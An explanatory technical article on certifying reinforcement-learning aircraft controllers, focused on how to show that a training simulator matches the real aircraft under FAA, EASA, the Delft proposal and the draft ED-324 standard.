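# Matching the training simulator to the deployment environment when certifying reinforcement-learning controllers

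## How controllers are trained in simulation and what certification requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and over many attempts learns to choose the actions that score well. Engineers use it to build controllers for drones, legged robots and, so far mostly in research, aircraft. Early attempts go badly, so the learning usually takes place in a training simulator, a software model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The finished controller then runs in its deployment environment, the real setting with real air, sensors and actuators. No simulator copies that setting exactly, and the differences that change how the controller performs are called the reality gap. To fly a learned controller in a certified aircraft, an organisation has to convince an aviation authority that this gap is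 small enough.

### A controller that learns to hold attitude

A controller might be trained to hold an aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw angles (its attitude) at commanded values. Fifty times a second, it reads the state, which consists of the three angles, how fast each is changing, the airspeed and the positions of the control surfaces. It then outputs an action, a set of commanded deflections for the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The change from one state to the next, a fiftieth of a second later, is called a transition. Each transition has a reward, for instance the negative of the squared attitude error minus a small penalty for moving the surfaces abruptly. An episode is one complete attempt at the task. It might start with the aircraft at a random bank angle and end after twenty seconds, or end early with a large penalty if the bank angle exceeds 60 degrees.

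The policy is the rule that turns each observed state into an action. In most current work it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) explain in the NASA report *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that at each step the program either takes the action with the highest expected reward (exploitation) or deliberately makes an inferior choice in the hope of finding something better (exploration). Exploration can make an attitude controller apply full rudder at the wrong moment, which is acceptable only in simulation.

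Researchers write the whole arrangement as a Markov decision process:

$$M = (S, A, P, R, \gamma, \rho_0)$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ is the reward function, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy $\pi$ with a high expected return:

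$$J_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right], \quad a_t = \pi(s_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Engineers write $R$, pick $\gamma$, and decide which quantities make up a state in $S$. The aircraft's hardware fixes $A$, and the simulator supplies $P$ and $\rho_0$. The simulator also affects $S$, because it and the policy together determine which states training reaches.

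The simulator uses an approximation of $P$, written $\hat{P}$. Training raises $J_{\hat{P}}(\pi)$, but passengers depend on $J_P(\pi)$, and the algorithm gets no data from the real $P$ unless someone supplies measurements from the aircraft.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real aircraft violate it whenever the state leaves out a variable that affects the next state. If an actuator takes a tenth of a second to respond, the next attitude depends on a command issued five steps earlier. A simulator that omits this delay satisfies the assumption but models the aircraft incorrectly.

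### Where the experience comes from and when learning stops

The attitude controller above learns by interaction, meaning that its own actions produce the transitions it learns from. A program can also learn from recorded data, such as logs of human pilots flying, without choosing any actions during training. This removes the need for a simulator, but *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) would still require the organisation to prove that the recordings represent the operating environment fairly and more or less completely. That is hard to do with pilots' logs, because competent pilots seldom let an aircraft reach the attitudes that a controller most needs to learn to recover from.

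How a controller learns is separate from when it stops learning, but papers use "online" and "offline" for both distinctions. Ribeiro and colleagues use "online" for learning by interaction and "offline" for learning from recordings, while van Wesel and Goodloe use "offline" for learning during development and "online" for learning after deployment. An attitude controller that trains by interacting with a simulator and never changes afterward is therefore online by the first definition and offline by the second.

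A frozen policy has its weights fixed before the authority approves it, so it applies the same rule throughout its service. A policy with continuing learning keeps changing in operation. Continuing learning could in principle repair a mismatch with the simulator, since the real aircraft would now be supplying the transitions, but the policy in flight would no longer be the one the authority approved. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that a learning program takes some of its properties from its data, so a guarantee proved earlier may fail after the program receives new inputs.

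The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) first guidance on machine learning covered only "nonadaptive" systems. Guillaume Soudain, who runs the agency's AI programme, explained in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that these are models that do not keep learning in operation. Developers can still retrain a frozen policy to produce a later version, but retraining can change the relation between inputs and actions throughout the network, and Ribeiro and colleagues treat the result as a new model. They propose that any change should restart certification for the most critical applications. For applications one level less critical, retraining would also restart certification, but an applicant could certify an extension to new situations separately after showing that the old behaviour had not changed.

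### Applicants, authorities and failure rates

Certification is the process by which an authority finds that a design meets the safety rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and EASA in the European Union. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, must provide the evidence. Each rule is a requirement the aircraft must meet, and a means of compliance is a way of showing that the aircraft meets it. Applicants may propose their own means of compliance.

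Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations is the central American rule for the systems of large aeroplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable, voluntary way to comply. The applicant lists the failure conditions that a system could cause or contribute to, classifies each by its worst effects, and shows that the severe ones are correspondingly rare.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
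|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra crew workload | Probable | Order of 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
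| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The average is the number of occurrences predicted over the life of every aeroplane of the type, divided by their total flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 60,000 hours each accumulates 60 million hours, so at 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of occurrences is 0.06. This fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is an event that nobody anticipates in the whole life of the type. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

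The figure of one in a billion is derived from historical accident rates. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Allotting a tenth of that risk to aircraft systems gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the remaining step, which assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 potentially fatal failure conditions and divides the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ for each.

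The FAA normally classifies any condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic. An attitude controller with full authority over a large aircraft's control surfaces would probably fall in that class, and Ribeiro and colleagues also give attitude control their highest safety-criticality rating. A controller with limited authority, which a pilot could easily override, might fall in a less severe class.

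The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, such as a sensor that stops working or a processor that locks up. It classifies a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an error, which can cause a failure but does not count as one. If a policy banks the wrong way because its simulator had the wrong aerodynamics, no part has failed, because the policy is computing exactly what its weights specify. Component failure rates therefore do not apply, and the applicant does not have to show that the policy chooses a disastrous action less than once in a billion hours.

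The applicant addresses errors through development assurance, a planned and documented set of activities meant to give adequate confidence that people have found and corrected them. Exhaustive testing can be enough for simple systems. The FAA accepts that such testing may be impossible or impractical for complex systems, and it lets applicants rely on development assurance instead, with a rigour that rises with the severity of the possible effects. Evidence about a training simulator is part of development assurance, and the severity class determines how much of that evidence the applicant must provide.

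Matching test environments to service conditions is an old idea in aircraft certification. Under the same rule, the applicant must show that equipment works throughout the aircraft's operating envelope and in reasonably expected weather, including turbulence and lightning. The FAA adds that service conditions should be no more severe than those for which the equipment has qualified. Electronics are tested on vibration tables and in temperature chambers, but the equivalent for a learned policy is much less settled.

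Formal rules for reinforcement learning are not yet in place. EASA's first rule proposal on AI covers supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data) but leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA (2026) has since extended its non-binding guidance to reinforcement learning in a draft that was open for comment until 12 August 2026. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, still lists its machine-learning standard, ED-324, as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

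### The operational design domain

Nobody can show that a controller works in all conditions, so the applicant declares an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. For the attitude controller, the ODD might give ranges for airspeed, altitude, aircraft mass, centre of gravity, turbulence and sensor noise. It might also exclude certain combinations, such as the highest mass with the rearmost centre of gravity.

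The term "operational design domain" (ODD) is also used for self-driving road vehicles. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) offered what they call a first rigorous characterisation for aviation in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. In EASA's framework, a related term, the operational domain, applies to the whole system, while the ODD applies to the part that contains the machine learning. The distinction matters in practice because "approach in moderate turbulence" describes the operation of an aircraft, but a policy receives only numbers from sensors, so somebody has to translate the description into ranges for those numbers. EASA gives limited guidance on that translation, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

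A September 2026 EASA discussion paper describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Training should therefore sample all the declared conditions, and the aircraft should stay within them in service. Meeting both requirements does not establish that the simulator was right, because it can cover every permitted airspeed and mass and still compute the wrong response to the elevator at each of them. In the notation of the decision process, the ODD limits the conditions under which $\hat{P}$ has to agree with $P$, but the applicant must still show that they agree.

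### Why the match matters more for a learned controller

Simulators have long been used in certification. The FAA lists simulator tests, along with ground and flight tests, as a way to substantiate the effects of failures. These tests check an existing design, so an inaccurate simulator may miss a fault, which then remains in the design when it reaches flight testing. When the simulator is also used to train the policy, its inaccuracies affect what the policy learns.

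A reduced version of the attitude controller makes the difference visible. Let $\theta$ be the pitch error, and suppose that the controller commands a pitch rate proportional to it, with gain $k$. In a simulator with instant actuators the error obeys

$$\dot{\theta}(t) = -k\,\theta(t)$$

and dies away for any positive $k$, faster as $k$ grows. The accumulated squared error is $\theta_0^2/2k$, so a gain of 20 per second costs a quarter as much as a gain of 5. Now let the real actuators respond after a delay $\tau$:

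$$\dot{\theta}(t) = -k\,\theta(t-\tau)$$

This system is stable only if $k\tau < \pi/2$. With a delay $\tau$ of 0.1 seconds, the gain $k$ must be below about 15.7 per second. The system still settles at a gain of 5, but at a gain of 20 it oscillates with growing amplitude.

An engineer choosing the gain by hand might have picked 5 or 20, and both would have passed in the faulty simulator, so the simulator could have hidden a bad choice but would not have caused it. A learning algorithm rewarded for small errors moves towards 20 because 20 scores better in that simulator. The penalty for abrupt surface movements would restrain it somewhat, but only if the engineers had set the penalty with the missing delay in mind. Policies can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors in far stranger ways.

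Reinforcement learning differs from conventional control design in degree. Control engineers also derive gains from mathematical models, sometimes by optimisation, and errors in those models can also lead to poor designs. But engineers can usually calculate how much extra delay or gain the finished control loop will tolerate before it becomes unstable, and they can leave room for what the model omits. Such a direct calculation is rarely possible for a neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues say that methods which approximate the relation between state and action, as neural networks do, cannot be fully explained or predicted. They also warn against assuming that behaviour learned in one environment will extend to another.

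More testing in the same simulator does not help, since the policy has already adapted to the simulator's errors. To show with 95% confidence that the policy causes a bad event at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour, an applicant would need about three billion hours of flight, or some 340,000 years, with no bad event observed. Enough computers running faster than real time might be able to simulate that many hours. But the resulting estimate, though very precise, would describe how often the policy goes wrong under $\hat{P}$, and it would apply to the aircraft only as far as separate evidence linked $\hat{P}$ to $P$.

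## What certification texts ask applicants to show about the simulator

No aviation rule yet in force specifies what evidence an applicant should give to link $\hat{P}$ to $P$. The most explicit list is in a 2024 conference paper by Ribeiro and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), an academic proposal, with no legal force, of requirements for certifying reinforcement learning in air transport. At the time, EASA's guidance covered only supervised learning, and an older EASA report on neural networks assumed that the training data already had the right distribution of inputs. Engineers can test that assumption on collected data, but in reinforcement learning the simulator and the policy together generate the inputs, so the assumption depends largely on having the right simulator.

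In their 2017 NASA report, Van Wesel and Goodloe considered how to verify reinforcement learning. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, they proposed checking which action the policy picks in each state and which sequences of actions follow, monitoring for incorrect actions, and detecting situations absent from the training data. A policy could pass the checks on single actions even if it had learned from wrong transitions. Checking sequences requires a good simulator, because the state in which the policy takes its second action depends on how the first affected the aircraft. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the checks on actions and add requirements for the simulator, which they count among the main elements of their framework.

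### Three declarations about the simulated environment

Under the Delft proposal, the applicant declares how closely the simulated environment matches the operational one. The declaration has separate parts on uncertainties, states and transitions.

The part on uncertainties covers every variable, perturbation and structural change that could matter in service. A perturbation is a disturbance or change, such as a gust, sensor noise or a delay, that moves the system away from its nominal behaviour. For the attitude controller, the list would include gusts, ice on the wings, the shift in the centre of gravity as fuel burns, and the tenth-of-a-second actuator delay. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that where unpredicted uncertainty is high, even an optimally trained policy may perform poorly once conditions move far from the modelled cases.

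The applicant compares the range of states feasible in operation with the range in which the developers tested the policy. If the set of possible states cannot be defined, the applicant declares a safe range instead. For example, a manufacturer that cannot say how steeply a severe gust might bank the aircraft could declare that the controller recovers from any bank up to 60 degrees. This is easier to test, but it does not establish how often the aircraft will bank beyond 60 degrees.

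On transitions, the applicant estimates how the environment will change in response to the policy's actions and takes into account how certain those estimates are. This part bears most directly on the reality gap, since it concerns the distance between $\hat{P}$ and $P$. The proposal does not specify how to express the certainty, and the choice matters a great deal. One option is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that for every state and action, the next-state distributions of the simulator and the aircraft differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on this measure. If the same policy starts from the same states in both, then over $T$ steps the probability of any event $E$, such as exceeding a 60-degree bank, differs by at most $T\varepsilon$:

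$$\left|\Pr_{P}(E) - \Pr_{\hat{P}}(E)\right| \le T\varepsilon$$

A twenty-second episode at fifty steps a second has 1,000 steps. To know the probability of exceeding 60 degrees to within one percentage point, the applicant would need an $\varepsilon$ of one in 100,000. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives a bound of 10, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The bound is a worst case, and a controller that keeps correcting its attitude will usually compensate for many small errors. Total variation can also be large when the error in a continuous quantity is tiny. In a system without noise, a simulator that is wrong by a thousandth of a degree has an $\varepsilon$ of 1. An applicant could therefore make the same simulator look hopeless or excellent by choosing the measure.

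Ribeiro and colleagues want the applicant to submit the software and code of the simulated training conditions, tests and a comprehensive analysis of the simulated environment, and the files that define the policy, such as the network's weights. An assessor at the authority could then read the code and find, for example, that the actuator model has no delay.

### How the requirements rise with risk

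The Delft framework has four levels, from D for the least risky applications to A for the most risky. The level depends on the worst foreseeable consequence and on how much authority the policy has relative to a human user. Requirements accumulate, so a Level B applicant must also meet those for C and D. An applicant who is unsure which level applies must assume the higher one.

| Level | Worst consequence | What the applicant must show about the training environment |
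|---|---|---|
| D | Minor: reduced safety margins that a person can cover | A declaration that training used a "fair representation" of the deployment environment |
| C | Major: less efficient operations, discomfort, or injuries to a few people | Proof of "a good degree of similarity" between simulator and deployment environment |
| B | Hazardous: possible fatal injuries | Proof that the simulator is similar; a full analysis of all states and actions; identification, categorisation, representation, testing and validation of the main uncertainties and perturbations |
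| A | Catastrophic: possibly many fatal injuries | Training in a safe real environment or in a simulator with a high level of fidelity; the same treatment as in Level B for "all possible ranges" of uncertainties and perturbations |

The full-authority attitude controller would presumably belong in Level A, but the paper is not quite consistent on this point. Its survey of applications gives attitude control the top criticality rating but the lower of two autonomy ratings. The paper defines that lower rating as decision support, which does not describe well a program that moves the control surfaces fifty times a second.

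Level C requires the applicant to prove a match that Level D only requires them to declare. The step from C to B is less clear, because Level C requires "a good degree of similarity" and Level B requires that the simulator be "similar", which if anything sounds weaker. Level B is more demanding because of the work it requires on uncertainties and perturbations. Level A then replaces similarity with fidelity, which Ribeiro and colleagues do not define. Fidelity usually means how completely, finely and plausibly a simulator represents the real system, and accuracy means how closely its outputs match measurements. A simulator could model each actuator's valves, pressures and friction in great detail, and so have high fidelity, but still be inaccurate because one wrong constant halved the delay.

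No row of the table covers transitions. An applicant must describe them and consider how certain they are, but the proposal does not specify how much certainty is sufficient at each level. Similar tables cover the simulated vehicle, run-time safeguards and retraining.

### Where the requirements are hard to apply

The proposal contains no measure of "a good degree of similarity", and a reasonable measure can favour the more dangerous of two simulators. Suppose that one simulator omits the actuator delay of 0.1 seconds but is otherwise exact, while another includes the delay but makes every response 10% too strong. An engineer compares both with recordings of a pilot pitching the aircraft gently up and down, one cycle every 12.6 seconds, or 0.5 radians per second. For a sinusoidal motion of frequency $\omega$, leaving out a delay $\tau$ produces an error, relative to the size of the response,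 of

$$2\sin\left(\frac{\omega\tau}{2}\right)$$

which here is about 5%. The simulator without the delay looks twice as good as the other one. But the delayed control loop from the previous section begins to oscillate at about 15.7 radians per second, and at that frequency the missing delay produces an error of 141%, while the other simulator is still only 10% out. The 10% error is also fairly harmless. Any gain that is stable in that simulator is stable on the aircraft too, because the real response is weaker. Pilots seldom move the controls back and forth two and a half times a second, so ordinary flight recordings would contain little evidence of the error that matters.

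The environment requirements at Level B include a full analysis of all states and actions, showing which states lead to which actions. This contradicts another part of the paper, where Ribeiro and colleagues say that such an analysis is possible only for tabular methods, which store a separate entry for each state, and not for approximate methods such as neural networks. A table for the attitude controller would be impractically large. The controller's state has ten variables (three angles, three rates, airspeed and three surface positions), so dividing each into 100 steps gives 10²⁰ states, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three million years. With ten steps per variable, the same computer would finish in under three hours, but each step in bank angle would be 12 degrees wide, far too coarse for holding an attitude.

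Their requirements for the learning algorithm make an exception at Levels A and B, where an applicant may use an approximate method if the policy operates only in state and action combinations that the developers have already tested. The environment requirements repeat the demand for a full analysis without mentioning the exception, though the sensible reading is that the exception applies there too. With continuous measurements, the aircraft will practically never return to exactly the same state, so applicants can use the exception only if there is a rule for how close an untested state must be to a tested one. The proposal contains no such rule. Even a perfect analysis of which action follows from which state would cover only the policy, not the simulator.

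At Level A, the applicant must validate "all possible ranges" of uncertainties and perturbations. No applicant can do this literally, because the atmosphere has no certified maximum gust. Existing rules avoid this problem by referring to reasonably expected conditions, and an authority could limit the requirement in the same way or restrict it to the declared ODD. The ranges would then be finite, but the applicant could still overlook a perturbation entirely. For example, a manufacturer that forgot the actuator delay could validate the full range of every item on its list and still train an unstable controller.

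Level A also allows training in a real environment if it is safe. If the attitude controller needed 100 million transitions, it would have to fly for about 560 hours over 100,000 attempts, and many of the early attempts would end in a steep bank, so no operator would do this with an airliner. Real-world training makes more sense for some of the other uses Ribeiro and colleagues have in mind, which include maintenance scheduling and revenue management, though few of those would be in Level A.

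The paper presents an initial framework, to be extended together with regulators. The plan is to try it on applications near the end of development to find out which requirements are hard to meet. Guidance on building a simulator and benchmarks for training environments are left to later work, as is a study of standards from other fields. European rules for automated driving already deal with the credibility of simulation. Benchmarks would help with Level C, and careful redrafting could fix Level B. The demand for "all possible ranges" needs an authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

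A more awkward problem is that the evidence and the rules depend on each other. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people may fully understand the differences between training and operation only once policies are in service, but policies can't enter service without a certification framework. Their Level D requires only a declaration, so operators could use low-risk policies first, measure how wrong the simulator was, and use the results to set standards for the higher levels.

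Another proposal leaves more of the reasoning to the applicant. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for machine learning, to produce assurance arguments for systems that use reinforcement learning. An assurance argument is a safety claim together with the evidence and reasoning for it. The paper's running example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision. An applicant might claim that a simulator is similar enough for a particular policy, choose a measure of similarity and defend that choice. This suits a field without agreed measures, but the authority needs enough expertise to notice, for example, when a comparison used manoeuvres too gentle to reveal a delay.

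### EASA's guidance and draft rules

EASA's documents are more authoritative than the Delft proposal but much less specific about training simulators. The agency began with concept papers, where it sets out the requirements it expects to place on applicants before formal rules exist. It published Issue 02 in March 2024 and said the text was not yet definitive or detailed guidance, though the agency could refer to it in individual certification projects. Issue 02 covered machine learning, including deep learning, with other approaches to follow in later issues.

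*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compares the European and American approaches. It reports that EASA's concept papers acknowledge reinforcement learning but treat it as more complex and do not fully address it. EASA would at first accept only offline supervised learning, where "offline" means that learning ends before deployment, as in van Wesel and Goodloe.

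EASA would also initially reject any machine-learning component that included items at item development assurance level (IDAL) A or B. The IDAL scale runs from A to E and sets how rigorously developers must work on a piece of software or hardware. Level A is the strictest and normally applies where an error could have catastrophic effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a component does not get a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system. The policy would therefore exclude a full-authority attitude controller trained by reinforcement learning because of how it learned, and probably also because of its level.

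Issue 02 still matters because its requirements are a likely starting point for later ones. It centers on learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to systems that learn from data. Applicants must find and correct errors in the learning process and show that the resulting system performs well enough, including on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of the objectives, most of which mean something different when the data come from a simulator.

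Applicants must check, for example, that their data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and suited to the intended operational domain. If the data are photographs of runways, engineers can compare them with the airports and weather that the aircraft will encounter. A policy's training data are the transitions that the simulator computed, so checking their accuracy means checking the simulator. The transitions also have no labels, because nobody has written down the correct rudder deflection for each state.

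Applicants must also test the finished model on independent data that reflect operational conditions. A network that finds runways in photographs can be tested on new photographs, because its output does not affect where the runway is. However, an attitude controller's commands affect its later inputs. If the policy would have issued a different command from the human pilot in a recorded flight, the rest of the recording no longer applies. An independent test of the policy therefore needs a simulator or an aircraft, and a test that reuses the training simulator is not independent of that simulator's errors.

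The objective on generalisation asks for measurable bounds on how much worse a model might perform on new inputs. Let $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy over $n$ simulated test episodes. Its distance from the return on the real aircraft satisfies

$$\left|J_P(\pi) - \hat{J}_n(\pi)\right| \le \left|J_P(\pi) - J_{\hat{P}}(\pi)\right| + \left|J_{\hat{P}}(\pi) - \hat{J}_n(\pi)\right|$$

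The last term is sampling error, which shrinks as the developers run more episodes. The usual statistical bounds on generalisation cover this error, because they assume that test and operational inputs come from the same distribution. The second-to-last term is the reality gap, measured in lost or gained return, and no number of simulated episodes reduces it. An applicant could meet the objective as engineers normally understand it for supervised learning and still have no bound on the reality gap, which matters most.

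The term "training environment" could also cause confusion. In Bezzecchi and colleagues' description of the concept papers, it means the hardware and software libraries on which learning runs. Applicants must identify this environment and, if they want certification credit for it, qualify it (show formally that it is dependable). In reinforcement learning, "environment" normally means the simulated world. An assessor might include the simulator under this objective because it is software, but a simulator can meet its specification exactly even if the specification has the wrong aerodynamics.

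EASA took its first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes the proposal as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

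EASA added reinforcement learning to its guidance in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released on 3 June 2026. EASA announced that this issue also covers symbolic AI and Level 3 applications. The AI levels describe the human role. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems cooperate with them and may act automatically under their oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The levels do not depend on how severe an error would be, so an attitude controller supervised by a pilot could be Level 2 and still need the strictest development assurance.

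The announcement contains nothing specific about simulators or training scenarios, so it leaves open whether EASA will ask for anything like the Delft declarations. The text is also still a proposal. EASA's consultation page, *More information on the concept paper consultation*, offers Proposed Issue 3 and a document for comments, but no final issue. EASA describes this as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, with a consolidation phase to follow.

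In the meantime, the conference paper gives some idea of how EASA thinks about evidence. The agency suggests that authorities ask what validation evidence an applicant has and whether it covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. They would also ask how the applicant selected and labelled its datasets and how it will detect declining performance after deployment. The maker of a learned attitude controller could answer the question about abnormal conditions entirely with simulated cases, unless the authority also asked how the simulator had been checked in those conditions.

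In the same paper, EASA says that an AI-based tool that aviation organisations use in their work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk. The same reasoning fits a training simulator, even if it is not AI-based. Extensive flight testing of the finished policy would reduce reliance on the simulator. The case for examining the simulator is strongest for conditions too dangerous or too rare to fly, such as a severe upset near the ground, because its output may be the only evidence.

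### The joint industry standard

Aviation authorities often accept industry standards as a means of compliance. The relevant one here is ED-324, also numbered ARP6983, which EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are developing through a joint committee set up in 2019. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification* reported that the committee had completed a seventh draft and opened it to comments from members and non-members. The publication date is uncertain. Slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's list gives the end of December 2026.

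Publishing ED-324/ARP6983 would not settle the requirements for a learned flight controller. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first release covers only IDAL C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE also plans a separate report, *Reinforcement Learning Considerations and Gap Analysis for ED-324/ARP6983*, targeted for 30 June 2027, which suggests that the committee does not expect ED-324 to be sufficient for reinforcement learning as it stands.

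Developers train a network on powerful computers and then transfer it to the more limited hardware on the aircraft, which may round numbers differently or run more slowly. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the draft standard requires developers to show that the network keeps its performance through this transfer, and they call the match between the trained and the installed network "fidelity". This match is not evidence about the simulator, though a reader could mistake it for that. An attitude controller trained in a simulator with no actuator delay could pass the check by producing the same deflections on both computers.

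### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, relies on existing certification processes except where they are clearly inadequate. The agency will begin with systems that no longer learn once in service, and with functions whose errors would do little harm. When an applicant needs a new method, the agency and the applicant work it out in an Issue Paper, which records how that applicant will show compliance on an unusual point.

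Collins Aerospace took a neural network through this process. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the advice, and its function has the low assurance level D. Collins, which employs one of the three engineers, gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an Issue Paper that set out the means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not describe the function as reinforcement learning. They say the network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. If that algorithm was available for comparison, developers could calculate the right answer for any flight and measure how far the network's answer was from it.

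Most learned controllers have no reference output to be checked against, which affects how well the FAA's emerging criteria fit them. In meetings with industry, the agency has described characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements for each system. One is precision, meaning how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data. An attitude controller has no such expected output, only a reward that reflects how well a series of actions turned out. Sensitivity, the change in output when the input is perturbed, is easy to apply because engineers can add noise to a measured bank angle and see how much the rudder command moves. The FAA also wants modelling data to cover the whole domain of valid inputs. A simulator can easily supply data for the whole operational design domain, but this coverage does not make the simulator accurate.

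The FAA has a related disagreement with the committee behind ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency finds the draft too concerned with the development process and would prefer more evaluation of the system that goes into service. For many machine-learning products, that would make the origin of the training data less important, since engineers could judge the finished model on its results. For a flight controller, much of that evaluation would still have to take place in simulation, so evidence about the simulator would be just as necessary.

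The roadmap may offer a better route because it favors gaining early experience where the risk is low, such as with experimental aircraft, uncrewed aircraft and cargo operations. A manufacturer could fly a learned controller on a small uncrewed aircraft, record how the aircraft responded to each command, and compare the recordings with the training simulator's predictions. The comparison would supply the kind of operational evidence that Ribeiro and colleagues say is missing, though results from a small drone would not necessarily carry over to an airliner with slower actuators and a flexible wing.

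No reinforcement-learning controller appears to have gone through civil aircraft certification yet. EASA's initial policy excluded reinforcement learning, and the FAA's best-documented approval concerns an advisory function that does not control the aircraft. The first applicant would have to negotiate with the authority over the evidence about its simulator, and other applicants might learn little from the outcome. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that authorities publish more detailed policy papers for common uses of AI, so that applicants know what to expect. They also warn that without agreement between the FAA and EASA, a manufacturer may have to do the certification work twice.

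## Listing the uncertainties and perturbations of the deployment environment

An applicant who has to defend a simulator needs to list the ways the aircraft could differ from it. At Levels B and A of the Delft framework, Ribeiro and colleagues want the applicant to identify, categorise, represent, test and validate the sources of uncertainty and perturbation. They do not define these five verbs, but a reasonable work plan would follow them in order, with engineers finding the sources, sorting them, building them into the simulator, running the policy against them, and checking the simulated versions against measurements.

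### Identifying and categorising the sources

Engineers can find sources of uncertainty and perturbation by following the signal around the control loop. The surroundings act on the aircraft through gusts and ice. Sensors add noise and constant offsets, and actuators have limited speed and travel. Delays arise at every stage, including in the computer, and Ribeiro and colleagues ask for an analysis of how long the policy takes to produce an action. Wear changes the parts slowly, for example when a linkage develops play. Other agents can also disturb the aircraft, since an aircraft ahead leaves a wake and a pilot may push against the controller.

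Some of these sources vary at random, such as wind gusts, which nobody can measure in advance however much weather data they collect. Others are fixed but imperfectly known. For example, an actuator design has a typical delay, but an engineer who has not measured it carefully might put it anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, a range that more measurement would narrow. Many entries are a mixture of both kinds. The actuator delay, for instance, also varies a little between units and with temperature.

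The simulator should draw a new value for sensor noise at every step, but draw a constant offset once and keep it for the whole episode. If it drew a new offset fifty times a second, a policy could average a second's worth of readings and reduce the error to about a seventh. The policy would then be unprepared for an offset that never changes.

The distinction also affects what a probability means. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the actuator's typical delay lies outside the range used in training. If it does, the delay will be outside that range on practically every flight of every aircraft with that actuator, not just on 1% of flights.

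Engineers also need to separate wrong parameters from missing physics. A simulator with the wrong mass can be put right by changing a number, but a simulator with no actuator delay has no number to change. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, express this formally for walking robots. Changing the simulator's parameters to $\xi$ has the same effect on the motion as adding some torque $f_\xi(s)$ at the joints in state $s$. Let $f_{\text{real}}(s)$ be the torque that would make the simulator match the robot. Varying the parameters can cover the reality gap only if

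$$f_{\text{real}} \in \{f_\xi : \xi \in \Xi\}$$

where $\Xi$ contains all the settings that the simulator allows.

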